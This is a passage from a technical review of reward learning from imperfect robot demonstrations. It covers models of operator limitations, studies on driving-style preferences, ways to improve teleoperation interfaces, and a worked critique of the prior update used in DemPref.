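Alternatively, the person may have chosen well from a poor set of options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, keep the Boltzmann rule but replace P(ξ | w, C) with P(ξ | w, Ĉ), where Ĉ is the robot's estimate of the motions this person could have produced. They treat her demonstration as a good choice from that set, even if a more skilled operator could have done much better.

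In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot to carry coffee upright, and the best she can do is spill 75% of it. The robot considers just two rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling. If it assumes that she could have produced anything from no spill to a complete spill, her motion spills more than most of the alternatives, so at any β above zero the robot infers that she wanted to spill. If it knows that her only other option was to tip out the whole cup, the same motion is evidence that she wanted to keep it upright.

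The robot will rarely know the set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask which mistake is safer. They prove that a robot that overestimates what she can do can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates her at worst learns nothing, as happens when Ĉ contains only her demonstration. The proofs assume that she always picks her best available motion. A wrong set may often do less harm than this worst case, since *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some kinds of mistake neither help nor hurt on average.

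Waiting for the person to reveal her limits doesn't work well, because she is trying to show good motions. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she can tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations.

They therefore generate the alternatives from her demonstrations in three ways. The first adds small random deformations to the path, as if she had nudged the joystick. The second searches for a similar path that needs fewer joystick inputs, and the third for one on which the inputs change less from moment to moment. All three produce motions that she could probably have made with the same or less care.

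They tested this with ten students who used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint Franka arm. Each task had a built-in handicap:

- To drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, the arm had to rotate, but participants could control only the gripper's position.
- While participants stacked a marker, the system added noise to the robot's motion.
- When they carried the coffee, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

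Participants gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The researchers then compared three learners. The first assumed that people could produce any motion, the second used only the random deformations, and the third used all three kinds of alternatives. The third learner's weights were closest to the true ones, and its motions lost the least reward. Participants also rated the third learner significantly higher than the other two.

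This is good evidence that the method helps when we already know the controls are the problem, but it doesn't show that the method can recognise such cases. Every participant wanted the cup upright, so nobody tilted it on purpose. If someone wanted to pour out most of the coffee, and the generated alternatives spilled even more, the robot could wrongly infer that she wanted to keep the cup upright.

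The method could also go wrong in the box example. Careless versions of the coffee demonstration fall even further short of what the person wanted, but in the box example she swings wider than she wanted. If she lifts the gripper, carries it around the box and lowers it, a version with fewer inputs might pass closer to the box. The learner would then mistake the extra clearance in her demonstration for a preference. Before relying on generated alternatives, a designer should check whether they are worse than the demonstration by the person's own standards.

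### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

A person can also choose badly because she misunderstands what the controls do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model her as nearly optimal in the world as she believes it to be. In state s, she picks action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summing over every action a′

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T̂(s′ | s, a)

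V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over every action a

Q is the value she expects from an action, which is the immediate reward plus the value V of the next state s′, discounted by γ. Ordinary IRL would draw s′ from the robot's real behaviour, but here it comes from T̂, her belief about what the action will do. If she thinks a twist will tilt the gripper forwards and it tilts sideways instead, the twist was still a sensible choice under T̂, and we can infer that she wanted a forward tilt.

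The method estimates T̂ from demonstrations of tasks with known rewards. It looks for the beliefs that make the operator's actions most probable, while keeping Q consistent with those beliefs. It needs more than one task, because if she always heads for the same target, her actions also fit the belief that every key leads straight there. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain her actions on all of them. Reddy and colleagues can also restrict T̂ to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that the model describes a person who confuses one button with another.

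The first test of the method used simulated people in a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. Each simulated person had a scrambled idea of what the four direction buttons did. The method recovered these beliefs more easily when the scrambling was the same in every square than when it varied from square to square. This matters for robot arms because the SpaceMouse set-up that Smith and Kennedy tested resembles the harder case, in that the effect of a twist depended on how the gripper had already turned.

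The researchers then tried to learn rewards from people with the same scrambling everywhere. Standard IRL failed, but it recovered accurate rewards once it used the estimated beliefs. Learning the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the tasks with known rewards supply information that the other demonstrations lack.

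Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. The assistance estimated where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With assistance, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that it carried out their *actions* rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant.

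The players' estimated beliefs matched a slower game than the real one. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that players misjudged the physics, but a player who understood the physics perfectly and reacted slowly might produce similar data. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help players whatever they believed about the physics. The model was useful for helping people steer, but the researchers tested its use for learning rewards only in simulation.

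The model also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so it would fit poorly while a beginner is still learning the controls. It can't explain the errors of someone who understands the controls but can't use them well. A person who knows that her keyboard can't move the gripper diagonally has no false belief, so a model that limits the motions she can choose from describes her better.

### When the controls are not the trouble

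All three models assume that the person was trying to show what she wanted the robot to do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with driving, an activity people already know well. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know one of the styles was theirs.

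The researchers scored how defensive each style was from measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions. Overall, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the fifteen preferred a different style on at least one of the four driving tasks. The statistical test treated each person's choices on different tasks as separate data points, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

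The preference also varied with the task. The difference was significant when a slow car forced a lane change in fast traffic, and when the car stopped at a light and turned left. On another lane-change task, people on average chose a style *less* defensive than their own. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that "we gave a lot of room", more than they would have left themselves. The recorded safety margin was wider than this person wanted, as it might be with the gripper and the box.

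People were also poor judges of how they drive. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. Better controls would do little to make people's demonstrations match the style they want.

In pilot tests, the simulator's sensitive steering and poor brakes caused jitter that let some drivers recognise their replays. One driver said they had stopped at a junction because they braked too early. The researchers adjusted the steering and brakes and smoothed the recordings before the main study. Some participants still found the steering or brakes difficult, so the controls may account for a small part of the difference.

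A later survey suggests that the result doesn't apply to everyone. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, researchers asked 352 volunteers how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive, and people generally wanted the car to be less aggressive than they are. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted the technology wanted a car that matched their own driving. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, and Basu's results give us reason to doubt those descriptions.

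### Tests for a particular demonstration

The table shows how four tests could separate the two explanations of the wide swing.

| Test | If the controls are the trouble | If she wants the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a marked path past the box with the same keyboard | The gripper still swings wide | The gripper follows the path |
| Do the original task on another interface | The clearance changes | The clearance stays about the same |
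| Practise, then repeat the task | The swing shrinks | The swing stays |
| Compare a replay with a tighter path | She picks the tighter path | She picks the replay |

The marked path gives the most direct measurement because we know what she is trying to do. If the path passes 1.5 units from the box and her gripper averages 2.4, the keyboard adds about 0.9. If she averages 2.5 when she chooses her own path, she probably meant about 1.6. These numbers are invented, but Reddy and colleagues and the 2022 study of β also used known goals to learn about a person's errors. The main risk is that she steers more carefully when she has a line to follow, which would make the keyboard look better than it is.

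Changing the interface measures less than it may seem to. If she wants the same thing on both devices, the intended value cancels when we compare the averages, which leaves roughly the difference between the systematic distortions, b₁ and b₂:

average on interface 1 − average on interface 2 ≈ b₁ − b₂

Suppose she averages 2.5 with the keyboard and 1.6 when she moves the arm by hand, over five attempts each. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32, so the 0.9 gap is unlikely to be chance. The gap shows that at least one interface distorts the motion, but not that she wants 1.6. If both averages are 2.5, she may want the clearance, or the two interfaces may distort the motion equally. Half the people should start with each interface, so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

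She doesn't have to steer the robot if she demonstrates with a hand-held tool. But Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) point out in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* that people using a hand-held gripper may make motions that the robot can't reproduce, for example because they are too quick. Their method uses a learned model of the robot to predict how closely it would follow a motion, and scores the match between 0 and 1. If her hand motion scores low, its difference from the keyboard motion may be due to the robot's limits and not the keyboard.

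None of the interface studies in the previous section changed the device to test what people intended, so treating a change in clearance as evidence about their intention is an inference from the error model.

The same is true of practice. If the swing shrinks as she gets better at steering, the controls are the likely cause, although she may also have learned that the robot can pass safely at closer range. If it doesn't shrink, we learn much less, because skill can't overcome some limits of a keyboard, and she may not improve in a short session. After 45 unassisted rounds of Lunar Lander, players on average rated their agreement that they had improved at only 3.08 out of 7.

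Basu and colleagues ran the full replay test, but for driving rather than a robot arm. Their precautions would apply to an arm too. The person shouldn't know which motion is hers, because people tend to prefer the one they believe is their own. The order should vary, and smoothing can remove jitter that would identify the recording, as long as it doesn't change the clearance. The alternative should differ mainly in clearance, since otherwise she may choose it because it is faster or smoother. One answer could be a guess, but someone with no preference would pick the tighter path in all five pairs only about 3% of the time.

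A replay shows what she wants but not why her recording differs from it. Basu's drivers often rejected their own style even though most of them could control the car. Combining the replay with the marked path helps explain the difference. If she prefers the tighter motion and can't follow the marked path, a better interface should help. If she prefers the tighter motion but follows the path easily, the swing is more likely to be a habit or a lack of effort, and a new interface may only record it more accurately. If she prefers the wide motion, the robot should keep its distance from the box, even if she also finds the keyboard hard to use.

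## Getting better demonstrations before learning from them

If a keyboard interface makes the gripper swing wide, the designer can improve the interface or keep the recordings and correct the reward later by asking people to compare robot motions. Improving the interface helps everyone who uses it afterwards, even if the robot simply copies the demonstrated motion. Comparisons take each person's time, but the answers don't depend on how well that person steers the robot.

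A repair helps most when it reduces the systematic distortion b. In the earlier example, halving the scatter would reduce the typical error of a single demonstration only from 1.12 to 1.03, while halving the distortion would reduce it to 0.71. Studies of repairs mostly report success, speed or consistency, so they rarely show whether the scatter or the distortion fell. Some repairs also add a new distortion, usually towards the designer's idea of a good motion.

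### Practice and instruction

The simplest fix is practice, but it is hard to know when someone has had enough. Li and colleagues let 12 people practise with each interface until they felt confident, which took less time for kinesthetic teaching than for teleoperation (p = 0.038). But feeling confident doesn't reliably show that someone is accurate. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), novices steered a simulated robot hand with their own hand movements. Each practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. One of the 19 reached the 45-minute limit and had to leave the study. Even after this practice, those with the ordinary display succeeded in only 53% of their trials.

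Instruction can correct mistakes that people don't notice on their own. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), most people without guidance varied the direction of their inputs but never the size. Guidance improved teaching quality by 79% on the skills people trained on and 64% on new ones, and the improvement lasted. An earlier study, *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), measured how well people taught one skill before and after guidance on another. Their quality score rose by 0.35, while the control group's hardly changed (p = 0.029).

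That score measures how informative the demonstrations are for the learning algorithm, not how well they match what the person wants. Advice about the controls, such as pushing the stick less far, carries little risk for reward learning, but advice to keep the gripper low would teach people to demonstrate the instructor's preference rather than their own.

### What the operator sees

A robot hand on a screen hides much of what it is about to touch. Yamaguchi and colleagues' interface, PointHand, replaces the hand with 11 points at its fingertips and joints. Eighteen novices each made 100 attempts to put a mug in a box, with six novices using each of three displays. One group saw the real shape of the hand, another saw all 11 points in colour, and the third saw only the thumb and index finger points in colour, with the others in grey. The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful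 demonstrations from each group. Some policies took a 3D point cloud of the scene as input, and others took only the hand points and two points on the mug. The last two columns show how often the policies succeeded within 400 time steps.

| Display | Successful attempts, of 600 | Policy observing the scene | Policy observing hand and mug points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand shape | 320 | 48% | 56% |
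| All points in colour | 352 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger in colour | 441 | 46% | 57% |

Four experts using the real shape succeeded in 360 of 400 attempts, so the best display closed over half of the gap between novices and experts. With six people per group and large differences between them, the researchers ran no significance tests on the collection results. The coloured points also brightened near the mug, so we can't tell whether people did better because they could see past the hand or because they had a contact cue. Both point displays had these advantages, but people did better with the one that highlighted fewer points. Its users also reported the lowest mental demand.

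The display that produced the most successes gave the worst data for one kind of policy and the best, by a small margin, for the other, so a designer can't judge a display by the number of successful demonstrations alone. For reward learning, I expect the operator needs to see everything the features measure. PointHand made the arm transparent because it wasn't directly involved in the task. If the reward included the arm's distance from a box, an operator who couldn't see the arm would have no way to show what distance she wanted.

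A display can also warn people about the robot's limits while they move. In experiments by Takahashi and colleagues, people's motions for inserting a peg often left the robot's workspace without feedback, but gradually moved inside it with feedback. The researchers think checking constantly probably adds to the workload when speed also matters. If a person slows down because of a warning, the learner shouldn't infer that they prefer slow motions.

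### Feedback after each attempt

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews each recording as soon as it ends. A vision-language model uses camera images taken every 2.5 seconds to estimate how far the task has progressed. Separate software measures jerk, stalling, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and commands close to their limits. A language model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when it happened, and what to change.

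The researchers tested it with three novices. On a task that involved passing an object between the robot's hands, the novice who received feedback succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who did not. One of the two without feedback was faster on average than the novice who received it. Because only one person received feedback, individual skill could explain the whole difference in success rates. An attempt counted as a success if it had at most three errors, and the error counts seem to come from the system itself, so the success rate may not be an independent check. The researchers did not train any policies on the recordings.

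In a separate test on 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It took 43 seconds to respond, or about 20 if it started during the attempt, while a human reviewer took 15. The system therefore saves the reviewer's labour but makes the operator wait longer.

The system's thresholds come from expert demonstrations, so it could treat an unusual preference as a fault. Someone who wants the robot to pause before it releases a cup might learn not to pause. The system also advised people to grasp the object at its far edge, to leave room for the other hand. This advice is sensible, but a learning algorithm shouldn't treat the resulting grip as the operator's unprompted choice.

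Replaying the motion avoids much of this problem, because the person decides what was wrong. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), visual feedback and replay made people's teaching more effective and more consistent. Replay also seemed to help them notice mistakes such as demonstrating for the wrong target. However, replay takes robot time after every attempt, and a person who sees a mistake may still be unable to avoid repeating it.

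### Control assistance

Assistance changes the command on its way to the robot. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, add a learned correction to what the operator does:

executed command = operator's command + α × correction

The number α limits the size of the correction, and rotations combine by multiplication instead of addition. To train the assistant, the researchers recorded less than five minutes of real teleoperation and built a simulated operator that replays short pieces of it. The assistant then learned through reinforcement learning which corrections led to success. The researchers also needed a calibrated simulator and a camera system that tracks the objects, so the method takes much more work than the recording alone.

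Twelve novices used the assistant to mesh gears and insert pegs, and four experienced operators used it to thread nuts. It raised success rates on all three tasks. The researchers then trained policies on gear-meshing data from five randomly chosen participants and tested each policy 20 times. When both datasets had the same number of *successful* demonstrations, the policy trained on assisted data completed 19 grasps and 9 insertions, while the policy trained on unassisted data completed 6 and 0. When both datasets came from the same number of *attempts*, the assisted policy completed 18 grasps and 11 insertions, and the unassisted policy completed 7 and 1. The first comparison is more informative because the difference can't be due to the assisted data containing more successes, though both comparisons cover only one task and a small group of people.

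Sha and colleagues attribute the improvement to more consistent alignment, contact timing and approach. Some of that consistency comes from the assistant's own reward, which favours success, an upright gripper, good alignment and low contact force. On the peg task, the assistant steadied the gripper directly above the peg, and the operator decided when to grasp. The reward's influence on the demonstrations hardly matters for seating a gear, since there may be only one good way to do it, but it matters much more when a robot passes a fragile box, because people may reasonably want different things.

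In a simple model of the box example, the assistant supplies a share g of the motion and steers towards a clearance d:

recorded clearance = (1 − g)(c + b) + g d

Here c is the clearance the person wants and b is the keyboard's distortion. Suppose b is 1.0, g is 0.8 and the designer has set d to 1.5. Someone who wants a clearance of 1.5 would record 2.5 without assistance and 1.7 with it, so the error falls from 1.0 to 0.2. Someone who wants 2.5 would record 3.5 without assistance and 1.9 with it. The clearances they want differ by 1.0, but their assisted recordings differ by only 0.2. A learner that knew g, b and d could calculate c from the recording, but doing so would multiply any noise in the recording by five.

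The assistant's target may also come from earlier demonstrations. In *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2024) add random noise to the operator's command, then remove it with a model trained on previous recordings. Adding more noise preserves less of the original command. Ten operators tried this on three tasks with a robot hand, half starting with assistance and half without. On the pick-and-place task, assistance raised success from about 50% to 90% and roughly doubled the number of demonstrations per hour. Operators only had to indicate the general movement, or give a brief command to start the next stage.

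Sha and colleagues retrain the assistant on the data it helped to produce. If the first recordings all swing wide, the assistant may learn to swing wide and steer later operators the same way. One setting gives the operator more control when her command and the combined command point in different directions. This protects operators who resist the assistant but not those who have learned to let it steer. The researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently once they have help, which the simulated operator doesn't model.

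A designer who learns a reward from assisted demonstrations should record the operator's commands and the assistant's corrections separately. The choice set C should contain the motions the operator could have produced with the assistant on. If these motions are nearly identical, the demonstration gives almost no information about the reward.

### Recording a few key poses

When people move the arm by hand, they can mark a few key poses instead of recording the whole motion, and software then computes the path between them. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) had 34 people without robotics experience teach a humanoid robot both ways. For tasks with a physical goal, such as closing a box, 16 people fully succeeded with continuous recording and 9 with key poses. Each demonstration took 34 seconds with key poses and 19 seconds with continuous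 recording.

When teaching with key poses, people often forgot poses to take the arm around an obstacle, and added them only after they saw the robot hit it. In the box example, a missing pose could make a careful person look indifferent to the box. The method also assumed a constant average speed, so people who wanted the robot to slow down had to record many poses close together. Animation experts rated gestures such as a salute as closer to perfect when they were taught with key poses (p = 0.03).

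*Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (2018) cites this study as evidence that novices demonstrate tasks more successfully with key poses. The study's results for gestures partly support that, but those for physical goals suggest the opposite.

Editing a supplied motion may be more useful than recording one from scratch. When 22 of the participants corrected a slightly faulty motion supplied by the researchers, 14 fully succeeded, compared with 10 when they edited their own. The supplied motion always came last, so practice may explain some of the difference. People also tended to stay close to the motion they started with. If the supplied motion passes the box at a certain distance, many people may keep that distance because it is acceptable, even if they would have chosen another.

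Software can also extract the key poses after a continuous recording. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) describes AWE, which does this with a line-simplification algorithm that drops points lying close to a straight line between others. The teacher can't forget to record a pose this way, but a large detour stays in the demonstration. HYDRA uses sparse poses for free movement and keeps the detailed motion for contact. Akgun and colleagues proposed letting the teacher switch by voice between recording key poses and recording continuous motion, and three people used this successfully on a scooping task.

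### Discarding bad recordings

Filtering demonstrations doesn't require changing the interface, but it wastes the effort spent on the discarded recordings and can lower performance. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), removing the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations always worked better than removing a random half on a Franka arm, but on the hardest task, keeping all of them worked slightly better than removing any.

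A quality score may not measure what its designer thinks. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, describes earlier work in which five of seven quality measures detected faulty recordings almost perfectly, but did so by measuring their length. A filter like that would remove demonstrations from anyone who prefers slow motions. The measure that detected faults best was also among the worst at choosing data to train a policy.

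Bedi then tested whether it helps to score each phase of a motion separately. In 64 of 80 simulated demonstrations, the gripper dropped the object early. Scoring by phase was not the best of the three filters on any of the three tasks. However, each filter kept 60 demonstrations, so even a perfect filter would have kept at least 44 of the faulty ones. Results also varied widely between training runs. The experiment provides reasonable evidence against the added complexity of scoring by phase, but weak evidence about how well filters work in general.

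Filtering by success creates a more serious problem for reward learning. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) began with demonstrations that had all succeeded. They trained a policy on these, let the robot try the task, and trained a classifier to tell the robot's successes from its failures. They then discarded the demonstrations that looked more like failures. This raised the final policy's success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, and fewer than 100 robot attempts could be enough to train the classifier.

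A robot's inability to copy a strategy is weak evidence about whether people wanted it. In the spoon-racking task, the unreliable strategies included holding the spoon by its edge and dropping it from above the rack. Suppose four people in ten drop the spoon because they want the gripper to stay away from clean plates. If the robot often misses when it drops the spoon, the filter removes those four people's demonstrations, and the reward learned from the other six will favour moving the gripper close to the plates.

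Designers can more safely discard recordings for mechanical reasons that don't depend on the demonstrator's style. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues restarted an attempt when the hand tracker failed and the arm moved in a way the operator hadn't commanded. Recordings that fail a success filter can still be useful for learning the reward, even if the designer leaves them out of policy training. The designer should also check whether the filter has removed most of one person's recordings.

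### When to stop repairing and ask

Some methods already weigh the value of a question against its cost. Bıyık and colleagues stop asking for comparisons when the expected information falls below the cost, which gave near-optimal results with simulated users. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses between types of feedback by their expected information, their cost and the chance that the person will respond. A baseline in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) compares the information from a preference question with the skill gained from a new demonstration, each relative to its cost.

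None of these methods includes repairing the interface, so the following rule is a judgement. The designer should first fix faults that have a known mechanical cause, such as delay or poor calibration. People can then practise in blocks of about five minutes, following a marked path before and after each block to measure their error. Each comparison took 45 seconds to generate in the Fetch study, so about six would fit in the same five minutes. If a block doesn't reduce the average error by more than the standard error of the change, comparisons are probably a better use of the time.

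Suppose the keyboard adds 0.9 to the clearance before practice and 0.8 after it. If the standard error is 0.32, as in the earlier comparison of two interfaces, an improvement of 0.1 is no reason to continue. The designer should also stop when the next repair would require the designer to decide something the person is supposed to decide, such as how much clearance to leave.

The rule applies only when the robot learns a reward. If it will copy the motion, it may be worth repairing the demonstration for longer, because better reward weights won't remove a detour from the recording. Asking and repairing can also overlap. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), five people taught a robot grocery-checkout tasks by re-ranking its proposed motions and moving individual waypoints by hand. They needed about three re-rankings and two corrections per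 task, or 5.5 minutes in total, and relied more on the corrections as the tasks got harder.

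## Turning demonstrations into a prior, and deciding how far to trust it

When further repairs to the interface aren't worth the time, the designer can still use the imperfect demonstrations. DemPref, the method from the Fetch study, turns them into a prior over reward weights, then corrects that prior with the person's answers to comparison questions. A prior that is too vague wastes information from the demonstrations, but with a prior that fits a clumsy motion too closely, the person may have to answer many extra questions to correct it.

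### How DemPref builds the prior

Palan and colleagues start with a uniform distribution on the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors w with length at most 1, so they favour no direction. The direction of w describes which things the person cares about more, such as clearance over height, and its length describes how strongly they care.

The person then gives n demonstrations, ξ₁ to ξₙ. DemPref adds up their features and gives each w in the ball a probability proportional to

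exp(β w · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ)])

The most probable w has length 1 and points in the direction of the summed features. β controls how quickly the probability falls as w turns away from that direction. If the features add up to (4, 6), the most probable w is 1.33 times as probable as the least probable one at β = 0.02, and 1.8 million times as probable at β = 1.

Bıyık and colleagues represent this distribution with a set of weight vectors sampled with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts at one w and proposes another. With symmetric proposals, it moves to the new w if that w is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new w's probability divided by the current one's. Over many steps, it visits each region of the ball in proportion to that region's probability.

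### The missing normalising sum

The Boltzmann rule divides exp(β R(ξ)) by a normalising sum over the choice set. For a fixed w, that sum is the same for every motion, so the probability of a motion is proportional to exp(β R(ξ)). But when the learner updates its beliefs, the motion is fixed and w varies. The sum changes with w, so it has to stay in the update:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ exp(β w · Σᵢ Φ(ξᵢ)) / Z(w)ⁿ

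Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · Φ(ξ′)), summing over every ξ′ in C

Palan and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, all leave Z(w) out of the demonstration update. They keep the sum for comparisons, where it has only one term per motion shown. Metropolis–Hastings doesn't fix the omission, because it only removes the need for the constant that normalizes the posterior, and Z(w) varies with w.

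Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from a set of possible motions, but without the sum, the method no longer does this. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) follows their approach for six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations.

An arm can follow infinitely many trajectories, so Z(w) is hard to calculate. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues work in a small grid world and treat a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, so each sum has only a few terms. Choosing one action at a time also suits unreliable controls, because a person can't plan a whole path in advance if she has to react to where each move takes her. For an arm, the designer could estimate Z(w) from a sample of motions, such as the alternatives that Jonnavittula and Losey generate from each demonstration.

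### A worked example

Suppose an arm reaches past a box, and the two features are closeness to the goal and clearance from the box. The learner considers only two weight vectors and assigns them equal prior probability. The true vector, A = (0.96, 0.28), puts most weight on closeness, while B = (0.28, 0.96) puts most weight on clearance. There are three possible motions.

| Motion | Closeness, clearance | Reward under A | Reward under B |
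|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10, 2 | 10.16 | 4.72 |
| Detour | 6, 8 | 8.00 | 9.36 |
| Clumsy | 4, 6 | 5.52 | 6.88 |

The person means to show the direct motion, but keyboard control produces the clumsy one. The clumsy motion is worse than the detour on both features, so nobody who values both would choose it.

Without the normalising sum, only the last row matters. B gives the clumsy motion 1.36 more reward than A does, so the odds in favour of B are exp(1.36β) to 1. The probability of B is 50.7% at β = 0.02 and 79.6% at β = 1. Three such demonstrations at β = 1 raise it to 98.3%.

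With the sum, the learner also considers what else she could have done. At β = 1, the clumsy motion has a probability of 0.86% under A and 7.66% under B. It is unlikely under both, but it scores 4.64 below the best motion under A and only 2.48 below the best under B. After one demonstration, the learner therefore assigns B a probability of 89.9%.

The full formula makes the learner more wrong here because it assumes she could have produced the direct motion. If her only options were instead the clumsy motion and an even worse one with features (1, 3), the clumsy motion would beat the alternative by 3.72 under both A and B, so A and B would stay equally likely. Restoring the normalising sum helps only if the choice set roughly matches the motions she could have produced.

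Now the robot shows her the direct motion and the detour, and she picks the direct one. With a choice β of 1, this answer has a probability of 89.7% under A and 0.96% under B, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 94. The table shows how far this answer corrects each prior.

| How the learner reads the clumsy motion | B before the answer | A after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No sum, β = 0.02, one demonstration | 50.7% | 98.9% |
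| No sum, β = 1, one demonstration | 79.6% | 96.0% |
| No sum, β = 1, three demonstrations | 98.3% | 61.3% |
| Sum over all three motions, β = 1, one demonstration | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| Sum over all three motions, β = 1, three demonstrations | 99.9% | 11.7% |
| Sum over the motions she could produce, β = 1, one demonstration | 50.0% | 98.9% |

With the full sum, the learner still gives B the higher probability after three demonstrations, despite her clear answer. A second answer as strong as the first would raise A to 92.5%. Each clumsy demonstration offsets almost half the evidence from one answer. Most questions would separate A from B less sharply than this one, so a real person might need to answer several more.

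At β = 0.02, the omission hardly matters in this example, since the full sum would give B 51.1% instead of 50.7%. This may be why DemPref can work despite the omission. At higher values of β, the omission makes the prior depend on where the designer puts the zero of each feature. If the designer measures clearance from a safety margin 3 units outside the box, every clearance falls by 3, but nobody's preferences between the motions change. The clumsy motion becomes (4, 3), and at β = 1 the published update switches from giving B 79.6% to giving A 66.4%. The full update still gives B 89.9%.

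Subtracting the average features of the possible motions from those of the demonstration is a partial fix that takes little compute. For small β, the logarithm of Z(w) is approximately a constant plus β times w times those average features, so the subtraction cancels most of it. In the example, this gives B 51.1% at β = 0.02, the same as the full update, and 90.6% at β = 1. The result at β = 1 is so close to that of the full update partly because the rewards are equally spread out under A and B. Before taking the average, the designer still has to decide which motions were possible.

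The two updates also differ in how strong they take her preferences to be. The published one always peaks where w has length 1, as if even a clumsy motion showed that she cared a great deal. The full update can favour a shorter w, because if w is zero, all three motions are equally likely and the clumsy one has a probability of 33%, far higher than under A or B.

The unit ball also contains (−1, 0), the weights of someone who wants to stay away from the goal. These weights give the clumsy motion a probability of 88%. With the wrong choice set, the full update can lead the robot to infer that she wanted the opposite of what she was trying to show.

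### What demonstrations added in simulation

Palan and colleagues tested whether the prior saves comparisons on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and the Fetch reaching task. They chose the true weights for each task and simulated a person who answered comparisons. They ran each task eight times with no demonstrations, eight times with one and eight times with three. To measure progress, they used the alignment score

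m = average of (w · w*) / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖) over the learner's distribution

where w* is the true weight vector. A score of 1 means that every sampled w points in exactly the right direction. The score ignores length, and it doesn't directly measure how well the robot would perform.

One demonstration and ten comparisons reached the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone on Driver, 35 on Lander and 20 on Fetch. The papers describe runs of 25 comparisons, so the Driver and Lander numbers must come from longer runs or from extending the curves. Each comparison took 45 seconds to generate in the Fetch user study, so needing ten fewer would save seven and a half minutes. Bıyık and colleagues report the same experiment, so their paper does not independently confirm the result.

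Three demonstrations were better than one on Lander, but on Driver they helped only during the first ten comparisons. On Fetch, three were worse than one but still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to good demonstrations being much harder to give on Fetch, so extra ones concentrate the prior further from the truth.

However, the demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true weights and searched for the motion with the highest reward. Nobody used a keyboard, so the difficulty can't have come from a person struggling to control the robot. The optimiser may have found poor motions on Fetch, since a search over an arm's movements can get stuck.

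The missing sum could also explain the result. The true Fetch weights were −0.6 on distance from the goal, −0.3 on height and 0.9 on distance from the box. If the features entered the update as plain distances, none of them could be negative, so the peak of the prior could not have negative weights. Its cosine similarity with the true weights would be at most 0.80, even with perfect demonstrations. One demonstration might then help the learner value distance from the box, while three would keep its estimate too close to the wrong weights. Neither paper tests this explanation, and a different scaling of the features would change the calculation.

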